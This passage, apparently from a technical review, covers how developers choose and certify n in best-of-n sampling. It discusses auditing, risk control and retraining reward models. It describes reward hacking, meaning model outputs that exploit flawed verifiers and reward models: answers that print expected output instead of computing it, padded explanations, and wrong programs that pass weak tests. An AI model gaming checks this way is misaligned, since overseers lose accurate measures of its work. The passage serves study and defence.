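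Earlier risk-control methods required the risk to move in one direction as the setting changed. *Learn then Test* does not, so it can be used even though bad answers can become rarer and then more common as n grows. But the order in which values of n are tested still affects how much the developer can certify. If more than 5% of ordinary answers are bad, a sequence that starts at n = 1 will probably fail immediately, so it makes more sense to start at a value that looked safe in a pilot study on other prompts. The sequence can also have several starting points, if the 5% allowed probability of error is divided among them.

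The same prompts can be reused for every n, because both rules allow dependent tests. Suppose the candidate values of n are 4, 8, 16 and so on up to 512, and each search adds samples to the previous one. Each doubling changes the winner half the time, so a prompt has 4.5 different winners on average instead of eight. Testing all eight values by fixed sequence then takes about 270 ratings on 59 prompts.

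The limit on faults holds for whichever certified n the developer chooses, even the one with the highest average rating in the same data. That average is subject to the winner's curse, so it needs to be estimated again on fresh data before it is reported.

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) reviews ways to reduce the labelling further. Sequential tests, unlike a test with a fixed sample size, remain valid whenever the developer decides to stop. Other methods combine many automatic ratings with a few trusted ones. The basic method averages the automatic ratings over many prompts, then corrects that average by the mean difference between trusted and automatic ratings on a smaller set. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the paired comparison above needs trusted ratings on about 385 prompts instead of 1,540,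 provided the automatic ratings cover many more prompts.

In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) apply risk control to a related choice, the length of a single chain of reasoning. Their program stops a model when its confidence is high enough, or when confidence rises too slowly for success to seem likely. They use labelled questions to set both thresholds so that the rate of errors caused by stopping stays below a chosen limit. The confidence threshold that met a given limit varied greatly between confidence measures, so it has to be set separately for each measure, just as a limit on n has to be set separately for each reward model.

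### Prompts hidden by the average

An average true gain of 0.02 from doubling n could mean a gain of 0.02 on every prompt, or a gain of 0.05 on 90% of prompts and a loss of 0.25 on the other 10%. Yano and colleagues define their four patterns of accuracy separately for each problem, and the same n can be too small for one problem and too large for another.

Average quality and the number of overrated answers can rise together, as Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, found in a small experiment. A language model continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The reward model had learned from comparisons in which a simulated annotator could reject both answers, so a score above zero meant "acceptable". Between n = 1 and n = 32, average true reward rose, but the number of unacceptable winners with a score above zero went from 104 to 210. (The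 paper gives 1,000 test prompts, but its reported precision of 88% would imply about 1,750 accepted answers, so the trend is more trustworthy than the counts.)

The search may have returned fewer bad answers overall, with more of them scoring high enough to look acceptable. This matters when a system uses the score to decide when to pass a question to a person. Rho and Lee's remedy is to sample in batches and accept an answer only if it scores above a threshold that rises with the number of draws. With two batches of 16, the number of bad answers that passed as acceptable fell from 210 to 63, while average true reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466.

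A developer can look for hidden losses by auditing each type of prompt separately, which requires about 60 faultless labels per type. Farzaneh and Simeone also describe tests that limit a quantile of the loss instead of its average, such as the loss exceeded on only a tenth of prompts. Neither approach finds the turning point of an individual prompt. Finding it would require repeated searches and ratings on the same prompt, or a rule such as label-free stopping.

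### Retraining on labelled winners

Labelled winners are also useful as training data, like an engineer's tested designs. A developer can pair an overrated winner with a lower-scoring answer that raters prefer, add the comparison to the training set and retrain the reward model. This correction is less certain than in engineering, where kriging reproduces every tested value exactly. A retrained reward model may still score the labelled answer incorrectly, and the correction helps on other prompts only if the error is general, such as a preference for length.

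The best evidence that retraining delays overoptimization comes from reinforcement learning. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports an experiment with four rounds of training and a gold reward model. Each round collected comparisons of answers from the latest language model, retrained the reward model on them and then trained the language model against it. In the first round, the gold score collapsed to below zero once KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at similar divergences.

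Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but it also gave the reward model more data. Reward models trained on only the newest comparisons had no more data than those from the first round, yet they held up much better, so the source of the comparisons matters as well as the number. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. A language model that had already overoptimized often failed to recover when training continued from it, so restarting each round from the original model was safer. Best-of-n needs no such restart because it always samples from the base policy.

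*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports a less favourable result from retraining a reward model on answers that had exploited the original. In a new training run, quality again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and most of the exploits were new. The retrained model's average accuracy on the test set was about the same as before, so it did not reveal the remaining weakness.

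Both experiments used far stronger optimization than best-of-n, which may run out of new exploits sooner, but neither experiment tested this.

Reweighting old comparisons is cheaper than collecting new ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model with more weight on answers that the updated language model is likely to write. This improved results on summarization and chat without new labels. For best-of-n, the weights would be the density ratios, n·u^(n−1), where u is the fraction of ordinary answers that score below the given answer. At n = 100, 10,000 ordinary answers weighted this way would be about as informative as 200 winners, the answers that best-of-n selects. Labelling a few hundred winners could therefore add as much information about the top of the ranking as a large existing dataset contains.

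The audit result no longer applies once the reward model is retrained, because the new model selects different answers. The developer has to audit again, on prompts that were not used for retraining.

### Searching for faults before optimization

Some faults can be found with little effort before any large search. One way to find them in verifiers, the programs that check answers automatically, is fuzzing, which feeds software many deliberately awkward inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) altered answers to mathematics, tool-use and coding tasks, for example by adding a contradictory result or printing the expected output instead of computing it. Ray ran each altered answer through a buggy verifier and a stricter one, and treated any answer that only the buggy one accepted as a candidate exploit.

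The buggy verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. Ray planted the bugs and designed the alterations to trigger them, so these rates don't estimate how common such faults are. Random sampling from a fixed set of answer templates found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 mathematics trials, and within four attempts in all of them. Even a small, random search can therefore find a fault that covers much of the space it samples.

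Ray also tested existing software. Math-verify, an open-source checker, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the correct value without presenting it as the final answer. Whether that is a bug depends on the required format. Jsonschema, a validator, accepted none of 80 bad tool calls, but only because it could not parse any of them. A low acceptance rate is therefore reassuring only if the checker evaluated the answers.

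Learned reward models have no stricter version to compare with. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, instead use a language model trained to prefer bad answers and steer its choice of each token towards a higher reward, which should produce bad answers with high scores. They also generate good answers with low scores, add both kinds to the training data and retrain. The new reward models were generally more robust to changes such as padding and misspelling, and best-of-n answers kept their quality. The repair therefore did no obvious harm, but this result doesn't show that a larger n became safe. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports somewhat stronger evidence from reinforcement learning, where language models trained against repaired reward models drifted less and a language-model judge preferred their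 answers.

An audit can find a fault without showing how much damage it will do. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, drew 16 programs per task from an untrained model and counted how many passed the usual three or so tests but failed a set of about 100 extra ones. This count predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs during later training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Yet training on the weaker tests lowered performance on new tasks by at most 0.75 percentage points, at 95% confidence. The training was short and the models were small, so this result may not hold in other settings.

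Zhang's other results are closer to best-of-n. The rate of wrong programs that received reward didn't grow during training, and the models already wrote the same kinds of wrong output before training. Ordinary samples from the base policy can therefore reveal common faults that selection will favour, though they easily miss rare ones.

The direction of a verifier's errors matters too. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had a model explain access-control decisions, a task in which a program can compute exactly which reasons are correct. They audited each flawed verifier by measuring how often it preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to score too high or too low. One verifier ignored irrelevant reasons, so it scored padded explanations too highly and preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time. Training against it raised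 the score it gave to 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Random noise only weakened the learning signal. The audit predicted the type of failure, but the size of the damage varied between replications. A developer can use such an audit to reject a reward model, but not to calculate a safe n.

### How deployed systems choose n

There is little public evidence about how companies set n in deployed systems. Researchers often fix n by convention or after a sweep, as Cobbe and colleagues did with n = 100. Farzaneh and Simeone write that developers typically choose such settings by grid search or similar methods, without formal guarantees. Wang and colleagues describe earlier rules for stopping a chain of reasoning as mostly hand-tuned. Neither work documents a deployed best-of-n system, so it is unclear how often companies audit the selected outputs before choosing n.

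### When the evaluator makes the same mistakes

An audit's main limitation is that it counts only the faults its raters recognize. If raters miss 40% of the faults in selected outputs, 60 faultless labels put an upper bound of 5% on the rate of visible faults and about 8% on the actual rate. If they miss every fault of some kind, the audit puts no bound on the rate of that kind, and more labels from the same raters won't help.

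Selection makes this problem worse because the selected output is the one scored highest by a model trained on human choices. It is therefore likely to have features that impress people, whether or not they make it better. Errors that the evaluator shares with the reward model also count as progress in the ratio test, as they do when a gold reward model is the evaluator.

Using a stronger language model as the evaluator is only a partial solution. In an exploratory test, Zhang asked two leading models to judge their own incorrect programs that had passed the weak tests. Both recognized the errors poorly, and even the best judge did far worse on them than on a weaker model's mistakes. Correcting the judge with some trusted labels removes its average bias, but Zhang cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2024) that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't cut the number of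 trusted labels needed by more than half.

The evaluator should use evidence that the reward model didn't have, for example by running a program on new tests, looking up the sources of a factual claim or giving an expert time to work through a proof. The developer can also measure the evaluator's miss rate by mixing known faults into the audit. If the evaluator catches all of 59 planted faults, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses at most 5% of faults like those. The planted faults should be ones that fooled the reward model, since obvious errors would make the miss rate look lower than it is. The test can't measure the miss rate for types of fault that nobody has discovered.
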